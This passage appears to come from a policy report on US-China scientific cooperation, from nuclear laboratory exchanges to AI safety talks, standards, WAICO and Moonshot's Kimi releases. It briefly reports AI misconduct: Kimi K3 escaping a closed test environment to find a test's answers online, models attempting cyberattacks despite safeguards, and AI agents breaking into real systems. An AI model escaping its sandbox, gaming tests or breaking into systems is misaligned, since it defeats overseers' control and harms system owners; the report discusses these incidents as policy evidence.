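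Joint research had a clearer effect in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990, after the experiment had helped them settle how to check compliance.

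The United States also helped Moscow guard against accidents. Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States was still well ahead in long-range missiles when it shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both sides would be safer if nobody could fire a Soviet weapon without permission, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

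China asked for the same help in 1982, when Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited its test site at Lop Nur. Agnew took the request back to Washington, but Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that by 1994, scientists at Los Alamos thought China might have got the help from Russia instead. The United States was ahead of both countries when they could have benefited from the locks, so the size of its lead does not explain why it treated them differently.

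After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American weapons laboratories worked directly with their Russian counterparts to keep bombs, nuclear materials and experts secure. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped start this programme and later edited a history of it, *Doomed to Cooperate*. He writes that the two sides worked "as peers" because both had long experience with nuclear weapons. Joint work in basic science built enough trust for them to move on to more sensitive subjects.

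The Russians were the Americans' equals only in science. Their laboratories were desperately short of money, and the United States cooperated mainly because they might lose control of nuclear material. The cooperation reduced that danger, but it did not prevent relations from collapsing over Ukraine or New START from expiring.

### American visitors in China's weapons laboratories

American scientists tried to renew contact with China in the 1960s but did not succeed until President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972. Over the next five years, about five scientific delegations a year travelled in each direction. The historian Pete Millwood, whom Hecker cites, argues that these exchanges helped the two governments establish formal relations in 1979. But politicians had to restore contact first, and both governments also wanted a partner against the Soviet Union.

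China's weapons scientists made good use of the opening. In 1988 Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with little-known ties to the weapons programme, brought five of the programme's scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. In 1990 Yang arranged for five Americans to visit Lop Nur and other weapons sites, even though three of them worked in intelligence.

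These contacts gave the Americans information they could not easily have got otherwise. In 1994 Du Xiangwan, a senior official of China's nuclear weapons academy who had also represented China at Pugwash seminars, told Hecker that China would certainly sign a nuclear test ban, but only after a few more tests. China signed in 1996, after those tests. Du's forecast was more accurate than the one Johnston made about a year later.

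The Chinese scientists were less open about what the remaining tests were for. In October 1994, they told Hecker's delegation that they needed the tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, without telling their guests, they tested a design that would later help China put several warheads on one missile, according to research by Hui Zhang of Harvard. China did not demonstrate the safety improvement, an explosive less likely to go off by accident, until its last tests in 1996.

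Scientific contact may nevertheless have made the test ban easier for China to accept. Chinese scientists had studied how the United States planned to use computer simulations and laboratory experiments to maintain its weapons, and were preparing to do something similar. A country loses less by giving up tests if it has another way to keep its weapons reliable. But the formal exchange programme between the laboratories cannot explain why China signed, because its first joint projects began in 1997, after China had signed.

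Hecker had wanted that programme to start with basic science, as in Russia. Officials in Washington worried about spying and about China's links to the Pakistani and North Korean weapons programmes, so they limited it to a few subjects such as securing nuclear material, controlling exports and verifying agreements. Its main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, which showed Chinese officials how to combine technologies to guard and track nuclear material.

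### How the Cox Report ended the exchanges

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had obtained detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox later concluded that China had stolen secrets about the most advanced American nuclear weapons. In March 1999 The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the laboratory soon dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with passing secrets to China. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

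A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the head of the CIA. It found that China had obtained classified information by spying and had probably used it to improve its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also advised the government to study the value of the laboratory contacts, since they could help with safety and non-proliferation. By then the political mood had turned against any contact, and Beijing broke off relations with the American laboratories. Hecker points out that nobody has proved the accusations of spying at Los Alamos.

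China was willing to resume the exchanges in 2004, but General Qian Shaojun, who ran its nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter from Washington stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", and the Obama administration did not send such a letter either. The wording mattered to the Chinese scientists because the Cox Report had persuaded many people in China, including some of their friends and relatives, that the scientists owed their success to theft. They wanted recognition as well as access, as do the scholars who now ask for AI talks between equals.

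Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes survived. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and the two countries later set up a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. But the United States lost its contacts inside China's weapons programme, and those contacts could have helped prepare for arms control. China's weapons laboratories kept working with Russia's.

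Hecker rejects the common American belief that China built its arsenal mainly by stealing. He thinks Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how Americans ran their laboratories, trained young scientists and checked computer models against experiments. China used these lessons to modernise its weapons academy, which Hecker now considers competitive in most of the technologies used to maintain weapons without testing them.

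Hecker's account of how much China learned gives critics of the exchanges a better argument than espionage, because it means contact can strengthen a rival even if no secret leaks. His account is more credible because he promoted the exchanges and has reason to defend them. But much of that learning came from students and researchers at ordinary American universities, and China went on modernising after contact between the laboratories ended.

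### When the pupil catches up

The first agreement the United States and China signed after establishing diplomatic relations in 1979 was on science and technology. It formally covers only cooperation between government agencies, but it also influences how universities and companies cooperate. The two governments renewed it in December 2024 with stricter terms. According to the US State Department, it now covers only basic research and does not support work on critical technologies such as AI.

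The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomacy over confrontation, describes the other changes in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. American researchers must get access to Chinese data and facilities in proportion to what Chinese researchers get in the United States. Government agencies must review joint projects, and a binding procedure settles disputes. The institute hopes that such rules will make the risks manageable so that cooperation can continue. It suggests that universities adopt similar rules, which would allow joint work on AI ethics, allow it on some AI methods only with safeguards, and prohibit it on military targeting.

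Collaboration between American and Chinese scientists had already been shrinking for years. The number of papers with both American and Chinese authors grew by more than 10% a year from 2005, peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 in 2022. American collaboration with the European Union grew by 21% between 2017 and 2024, so American scientists were not withdrawing from international work in general. The fall was steepest in sensitive fields. Over a decade, joint American and Chinese work on advanced uses of neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, fell by 54%, while joint work on seismic imaging rose by 42%.

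Chinese and American scientists worked together more and more while China was weaker, and less once it had nearly caught up. China overtook the United States in the number of scientific articles around 2020. Its rise is one possible cause of the decline in collaboration. Another is US policy, since the government began investigating researchers with Chinese ties in 2018 and later restricted visas. But those measures were partly a response to China's growing strength, which suggests that scientific contact can become harder to sustain when rivals are nearly equal.

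China's reasons for cooperating have changed too. The Quincy Institute's *China’s Evolving Strategy for International Science and Technology Cooperation* distinguishes four periods:

- From 1978, China needed foreign help to rebuild universities and laboratories that the Cultural Revolution had damaged.
- In the 1990s and early 2000s, it imported technology and learned from foreign companies and institutions.
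- From 2006, it put more emphasis on its own innovation but still relied heavily on foreign partners.
- Since about 2012, it has treated science as a matter of national security and has increasingly hosted, funded and led international projects itself.

In 1979 the United States could offer training and equipment that China badly needed. A similar offer would have less influence on Beijing now. The share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from more than 35% in 2000 to less than 18% in 2023, while China's output and influence kept growing. Some Chinese scientists avoid American partners because they fear for their careers. China still seeks foreign help in fields where it is weak, which probably include frontier AI, but it wants a say in what the partners study and where. Many foreign researchers are wary of working in China on those terms because of political controls and limits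 on access to data.

### What rivals could share about AI safety

Joint research on AI safety is harder to separate from military and commercial strength than research on locks for bombs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them more useful.

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether a joint project would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. They apply these tests to four kinds of work.

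| Area | Example | What could go wrong | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | A rival learns about hardware and security, or hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Publish the designs and pay people to find flaws |
| Common procedures | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country shapes the rules to suit its own companies | Keep to what both sides already know |
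| Shared infrastructure | A joint computing centre for safety research | A rival uses the computers for other work or plants a hidden way in | Build verification into the centre |
| Testing of models | Measuring whether a model could help make a weapon | A rival learns military secrets or ways to get more out of its own models | Begin with less sensitive faults, such as biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and common procedures the areas where rivals can most easily share research. Verification research mostly produces ways to confirm claims a country has already made, so it need not reveal anything new about that country's models. Drafting common procedures mostly involves writing down existing knowledge.

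Research on testing is riskier to share because testers try to find the most a model can do, and developers can use what they find to improve their models. For instance, testers discovered that many models solved problems better when told to "think step by step", and developers then built that instruction into some of their products. Governments will be least willing to share the tests that matter most for public safety, which cover biological weapons and cyberattacks.

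Bucknall and colleagues do not estimate how much any of this work would reduce the danger from AI. Low risk alone is a poor reason to choose a project, since two countries could safely cooperate on something useless. Verification is a stronger candidate than most, because any limits on training would depend on it.

Chinese and American scientists already cooperate on some AI safety research. In the years up to 2022, American papers on AI safety had co-authors from China more often than from any other foreign country, although most had no foreign co-author. In 2024, experts from both countries also contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety, along with experts from 28 other countries, the European Union and the United Nations.

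### Whether governments listen

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, are a modern counterpart to Pugwash. They bring together prominent AI scientists from China and Western countries, who issue joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification.

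These statements are hard to connect to anything the two governments have done. Neither government has made the red lines part of an agreement with the other. Bucknall and colleagues, two of whom work for the organisation that runs the dialogues, mention them as calls for cooperation and do not credit them with any official decision. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles some of what the scientists want, but AI agents had broken into real computer systems that summer, which is a more likely cause.

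Unofficial talks about nuclear weapons have a similar record. In 2020, Brad Roberts of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reviewed such talks between Americans and Chinese. According to Hecker, Roberts found that they helped each side understand the other's doctrines and terms but produced no lasting change in policy and did little to reduce mistrust. Hecker himself briefed every administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on his visits to North Korea's nuclear sites, with little effect on American policy.

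Contact between scientists from rival countries can sometimes persuade a government that a danger is real. When Hecker first raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they saw it as largely a foreign problem. Changing their minds took several visits and workshops, which drew on the attacks of September 2001 and on nuclear material left behind at a Soviet test site. The coming Olympics also gave Beijing its own reason to listen. Scientists could similarly use real AI incidents to show officials how a system might escape its developers' control, which would matter most where a government still doubts the danger.

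### More to contribute and more to lose

China's rise makes it a more useful partner and a more dangerous one to help. In a simplified example using the values from the earlier truce calculation (100 for winning the AI race and −200 for losing it), each percentage-point rise in China's chance of winning lowers the expected value for the United States by 3. If a disaster would be a loss of 200, each percentage point by which joint research lowers the risk of disaster raises the expected value by 2.

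| Joint project | Fall in risk of disaster | Rise in China's chance of winning | Net value to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is years behind | 1 point | 0.1 points | +1.7 |
| China is close behind | 1 point | 1 point | −1 |
| China is close behind, and its scientists double the safety gain | 2 points | 1 point | +1 |
| China is close behind, but the project is on verification and hardly improves its models | 1 point | 0.1 points | +1.7 |

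These invented numbers illustrate why a closer rival can be a worse partner for general safety research but still a good one for verification. They also show that a rival's scientific strength could outweigh the greater risk if it leads to much better safety work. China's large number of AI researchers makes that plausible, but paper counts don't measure how much Chinese scientists would add to a particular project.

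Beijing faces a similar choice. It has more to protect than it did in the 1980s, and an American partner could learn where its models and chips are weak. But China still has more to gain from American knowledge of frontier AI than the United States has from Chinese knowledge, so Washington is likely to be more reluctant to share.

A project that both governments should want on these terms could still fail for political reasons. After the Cox Report, Hecker and Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons academy, agreed that any new cooperation between the laboratories would need close government involvement. Clear rules might protect scientists from suspicion, but the renewed science agreement has not ended that suspicion. *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit taxpayer-funded American research, and Hecker finds it alarmingly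 similar to the Cox Report.

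## Whether scientific leaders accept common safety standards or try to write them

Rivals can draft common safety procedures without revealing much about their models, but they still have to agree on whose procedures to use. China leads in published AI research but trails in frontier models, so it has some of the motives of both a leader and a latecomer.

### Why a country might sign, refuse or write its own rules

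A leading country may accept a common standard because it wants to look responsible. Richard Ghiasy of Leiden University described AI regulation as an area where China and the United States could both present themselves as responsible powers, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*. A country with a large and respected scientific community has more of this reputation to lose.

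But a leader may also refuse a standard because it would be the first affected. If every model as capable as today's best American one had to spend 60 days with outside testers before release, American companies would face the delay immediately. Chinese companies would face it only in six or seven months, when their models reached that level.

A strong country can also promote the rules it already has. Suppose a common standard is worth 10 to a country that already uses it, but only 6 to a country that has to switch from its own rules. The second country will switch if keeping its own rules is worth only 3, but not if a large home market and many foreign customers make them worth 7. A country's rise can therefore lead it to promote its own rules instead of accepting another country's. But if separate rules are worth 7 to each country, the two would still do better together with one standard,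 worth 16 in total, than with two, worth 14. The country whose rules prevailed could compensate the other for switching and still be better off.

A country that is catching up in science may agree to rules written by others to gain influence over later ones. It may also reject rules made without it, as China did with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

### What each government has signed

The table shows how the two governments have responded to the main international documents on civilian AI.

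| Document | Who led the drafting | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | United States | Co-sponsored | Proposed it |
| Seoul government statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Did not sign | Signed |
| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | Council of Europe | Did not sign | Signed but has not ratified |
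| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France and India | Signed | Refused |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China | Signed and ratified | Has not joined |

The Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, was the first international agreement that both China and the United States had signed since 2018. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul, but that the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the safety pledges developers made there.

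The Paris statement called for AI that is open, inclusive, safe and sustainable, but contained no tests, thresholds or limits on what companies could build. Longterm Wiki's *International Coordination Mechanisms* reports that 61 countries were at the summit and that the United States and Britain abstained. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

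The change of president in January 2025 explains the American refusal to sign the Paris statement better than any change in the country's position in the AI race. The United States was already ahead of China in 2023, when it signed at Bletchley. The Paris statement was not binding, so refusing it did not spare the leading country any constraints. Britain, which is far behind both countries in frontier AI, also refused, complaining that the text lacked clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough.

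China's signatures are equally weak evidence that it would accept real constraints, since the documents it signed before 2026 required it to give up almost nothing. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* explains that the Council of Europe convention, which the United States signed, is legally binding. But American officials took part in the negotiations, and the final text exempts national security and gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies. Neither government has yet accepted a binding international standard for testing frontier models.

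### An organisation of China's own

In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their political systems, and opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

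The founding treaty limits the organisation to civilian AI and tasks it with aligning its members' rules and technical standards, according to the legal scholar Magliveras (2026). Any state may apply to join. Members try to decide by consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision. Two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 founding states joined, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 votes could be enough to pass a rule. Each member has one vote, so in principle the others could outvote China.

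China's influence is more likely to come from preparing the organisation's decisions. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the treaty does not cap how much of the budget one donor may provide. Сытник points out in *Интеллектуальное большинство* that the treaty also creates no permanent, independent body of scientific experts. That is a serious weakness in an organisation meant to align technical standards. Chinese researchers may well be able to write good safety tests, but a member with few AI scientists of its own would have no independent advice within the organisation on whether to trust those tests.

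Twenty-nine states signed the treaty on 16 July 2026, and there were 38 founders by mid-August. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union, and India has not joined either. Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reported in early November that China was the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted the treaty later that month, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

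The treaty needs three ratifications to enter into force, and it is unclear whether it has them. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date it enters into force, but the Russian government's decree took effect that day, so the article may have confused the treaty with the decree. The members have already held their first meeting in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

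Specialists disagree about what China wants from the organisation. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Central European Asian-studies institute CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 describes it as a way to make China's state-centred approach to AI look normal. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová thinks it has more to do with development. China has promised training, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system, and Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread mainly through Chinese models and infrastructure. Her reading better fits what China has offered so far, because the founders have been promised technology but given no safety test that their developers must pass.

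Blablová also sees a possible safety benefit. If the organisation persuaded Chinese developers to test more rigorously, the many people worldwide who download their models would be safer, even if the United States never joined.

China has invited the United States to join Waico, and Ambassador Xie Feng repeated the invitation before November's APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Washington has instead been building Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. It has drafted a warning that members who also join a competing Chinese system could lose their place, according to Сытник. Kazakhstan already belongs to both. If Washington carried out the threat, countries like Kazakhstan would have to choose a side, and a single safety standard would be harder to agree on.

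### Rules at home

Chinese guidance now covers many of the dangers that worry American safety researchers. In September 2025 a national standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It lists risks including loss of human control, help with making weapons of mass destruction and the misuse of open-weight models, but companies are not legally required to follow it. China's binding 2023 rules for public chatbots deal largely with what a chatbot may tell its users.

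Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, had published a more technical framework for frontier models that July. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that copies itself, and sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar frameworks, which require stronger safeguards as a model becomes more capable. The Chinese framework does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

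China also has a counterpart to the British and American government institutes that study AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing universities and research institutes. It gives foreign experts a partner to talk to but has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

The US government also relies mainly on voluntary promises. In September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard, each company promised four layers of control:

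- It will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
- A board committee will receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It lets each company choose its auditor and sets no common method of testing, so two companies could both pass an audit even if one faced much easier tests. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. A California law passed in 2025 already requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

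With the accord, an administration that had rejected the language of safety in Paris endorsed safety checks at home. The timing suggests that the AI break-ins of the preceding months influenced this decision more than any foreign standard did. Rivalry with China probably influenced the accord's contents, since Trump opposes a slowdown and none of the four layers requires a company to delay a model for a fixed time.

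### What similar wording does not prove

The two countries' documents share many phrases, which may make the countries seem close to a common standard. To test this impression, Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 documents that they had collected in April 2024, including government policies, company white papers and papers describing new models. Researchers fluent in both languages labelled each relevant passage, line by line, by the risk or policy it discussed. Two of them then judged separately whether the countries' positions on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

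Researchers found at least moderate overlap between the two countries on every major risk except privacy. It was strong, for example, on the need to tell users how an AI system works. The countries also had similar views on the importance of reliable systems and on consulting companies, experts and the public.

The study is a useful guide to subjects that diplomats could discuss, but a poor one to what either government would agree to do. It used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and Trump cancelled an important American source, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025. Despite similar wording in 2024, the two governments took different positions in Paris less than a year later.

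People can also use the same words to mean different things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". China (2025) told a UN commission that countries should give equal weight to development and *anquan*. An American engineer might take this to be about models escaping control, while a Chinese official might think just as much of political stability. Even if both sides mean the same thing by "reliable", they may disagree about how often a model may fail, who should test it and what happens if it fails the test. A company's behaviour when safety conflicts with its other interests is better evidence of its standards than the wording of its policies.

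### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 offers unusually good evidence of this kind, because the company measured the effect of a safety decision. Its earlier model, Kimi K3, had worried foreign governments. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it completed their entire simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 also escaped a closed test environment in August to look for a test's answers online.

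During training, Moonshot noticed that the new model's hacking skills were steadily improving. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release but kept the general programming tasks.

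It then gave both versions the same test. Each received a program's source code, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw and up to three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

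The removals doubled the share of hacking tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The rest of the improvement apparently came from better general programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The released model remained competitive at programming. On a separate test, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

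The test is better for comparing the two versions than for measuring how dangerous either is. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never gained full control of a program in a similar test by UK AISI and CAISI. The figures also come from Moonshot itself. Anyone who downloads the model can try to train the missing skills back into it.

Moonshot says it aims not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open-weight models, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The company says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as organisations that need to check old software nobody has inspected for years.

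This rule is easy to follow for a company that is behind. Each time an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, the rule lets Moonshot release a better one too. If Chinese models overtook American ones, the same rule would require Moonshot to hold back its best work, which would show much more about its commitment. The rule also treats open and closed models alike, although American companies' public models refuse many requests for help with attacks. A criminal may get more use from a slightly weaker model that never refuses.

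One company's restraint achieves little by itself, as DeepSeek's result shows. Kimi would have been better than DeepSeek's model at this test, but the removals made it worse, and an attacker could download DeepSeek's instead. If both companies had to meet the same limit, neither would lose customers to the other by obeying it, and the attacker would have fewer alternatives.

The Chinese government may be moving towards a binding rule. A week before the release, it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that search for software flaws. Moonshot may have acted out of concern about misuse, to get ahead of the new rules, or to answer criticism from Washington, which had accused it in July of using banned chips. Whatever the reason, a Chinese developer published a rule for its releases and measured what it gave up by following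 it, and other companies could do the same without waiting for a treaty.

### Gene editing after He Jiankui

In biology, for example, China tightened its rules after one of its own scientists caused an international scandal. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists quickly condemned the experiment in a public letter and warned that it had badly damaged the reputation of Chinese research.

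Since 2003, Chinese guidelines had forbidden using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but they carried little threat of punishment. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. An amendment that took effect in March 2021 made implanting an edited human embryo a crime in itself, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In 2024 new ethical guidelines ruled out clinical research that would edit genes a child could pass on.

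China seems to have acted partly to protect its reputation, and its scientific standing gave it more reputation to protect. Chinese researchers had been pioneers in gene editing and wanted foreign colleagues and journals to keep trusting their work. But the government also had domestic reasons to act, since it does not like scientists to embarrass it or evade its control.

The United States reached a similar result without an agreement. Since 2015, Congress has used the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The two countries' rules could converge because neither expected to gain much wealth or power from gene-edited babies. Both remained free to develop gene therapies for existing patients, which are far more valuable.

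China's proposed ban on exporting malware generators would similarly restrict a dangerous use and leave most of the industry alone. Requiring frontier models to pass a safety test before release would cost much more. He Jiankui's experiment also harmed identifiable children and had an obvious culprit, whereas a government embarrassed by a runaway AI agent could blame the user, the developer or a foreign saboteur.

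## What the US-China talks of 2023 to 2026 show about the obstacles

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to humans, and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They have not agreed to limit how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it. President Trump refused closer cooperation in September 2026, citing the American lead, but several of the other obstacles have little to do with which country is ahead.

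### From Bletchley to Busan

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier AI in November 2023. Two weeks later, President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They never held a second round.

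In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their accounts of the meeting. It remains the clearest limit on a use of AI that both governments have put in writing.

Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 produced a trade truce but no agreement on AI. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the United States had just extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China had replied with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments shelved these measures under the truce.

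### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Anthropic had recently withheld its model Mythos from the public.

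Before the dialogue began, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as Beijing's terms. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes two conditions in the post: that the talks separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that Washington first show that any rules would bind American companies too, for instance by having outsiders audit Anthropic. The post also raised the possibility of testing dangerous capabilities jointly. Washington had reportedly suggested a looser arrangement, in which AI companies in both countries would "police themselves" and share information about attacks.

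The Center for American Progress argues that the United States had largely met the condition about its own companies, because it had delayed the release of American models without restricting Chinese open-weight ones. But the US government keeps its framework for testing models secret, so Beijing cannot tell how binding it is.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But officials had already met in Geneva two years earlier, so the ministry's description suggests that little of that effort had survived.

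At the Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel and to hold another AI dialogue by November. They also promised a memorandum on preventing military crises. They did not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and Beijing calls the AI dialogue.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be a first step towards a common safety standard. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary of the plans did not mention testing.

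Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to create some joint safeguards, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made using AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. The promise Bessent described covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but its basis is weaker because it rests on his account.

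The second AI dialogue was due by the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November. It is unclear whether officials met that day or agreed on anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Whether the talks followed the gap or the shocks

The table lists the talks alongside the most relevant recent events and estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models. The estimates come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

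| Talks | Result on AI | Model gap | Recent shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and San Francisco, November 2023 | Shared warning, promise to talk | Between 4 and 14 months | Sudden spread of chatbots |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint statement | Between 4 and 14 months | None comparable |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Between 4 and 14 months | None comparable |
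| Busan, October 2025 | None | Growing, from 3–4 months in July to about 7 by December | DeepSeek's R1, in January |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Promise to start a dialogue | 6–8 months | Mythos |
| Washington, September 2026 | Incident channel | 6–7 months | Agent break-ins |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken promises on safeguards and military AI | 6–7 months, possibly growing | More agent incidents disclosed |

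In 2026 the talks tracked the shocks more closely than they tracked the gap. Measured in months, the gap changed little between May and September, while the two governments went from having no AI talks to planning an incident channel. The subjects of the talks also fit the shocks. In May Bessent wanted to keep models like Mythos away from criminals. In September, after AI agents had broken into real systems, the two governments wanted a way to report such incidents.

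The Busan meeting counts somewhat against the view that near-equality leads rivals to negotiate. In July 2025 the gap between the two countries was as narrow as Epoch AI had ever measured it, yet Trump and Xi agreed on nothing about AI when they met that October. However, they were in the middle of a trade war, which may have left little room for anything else.

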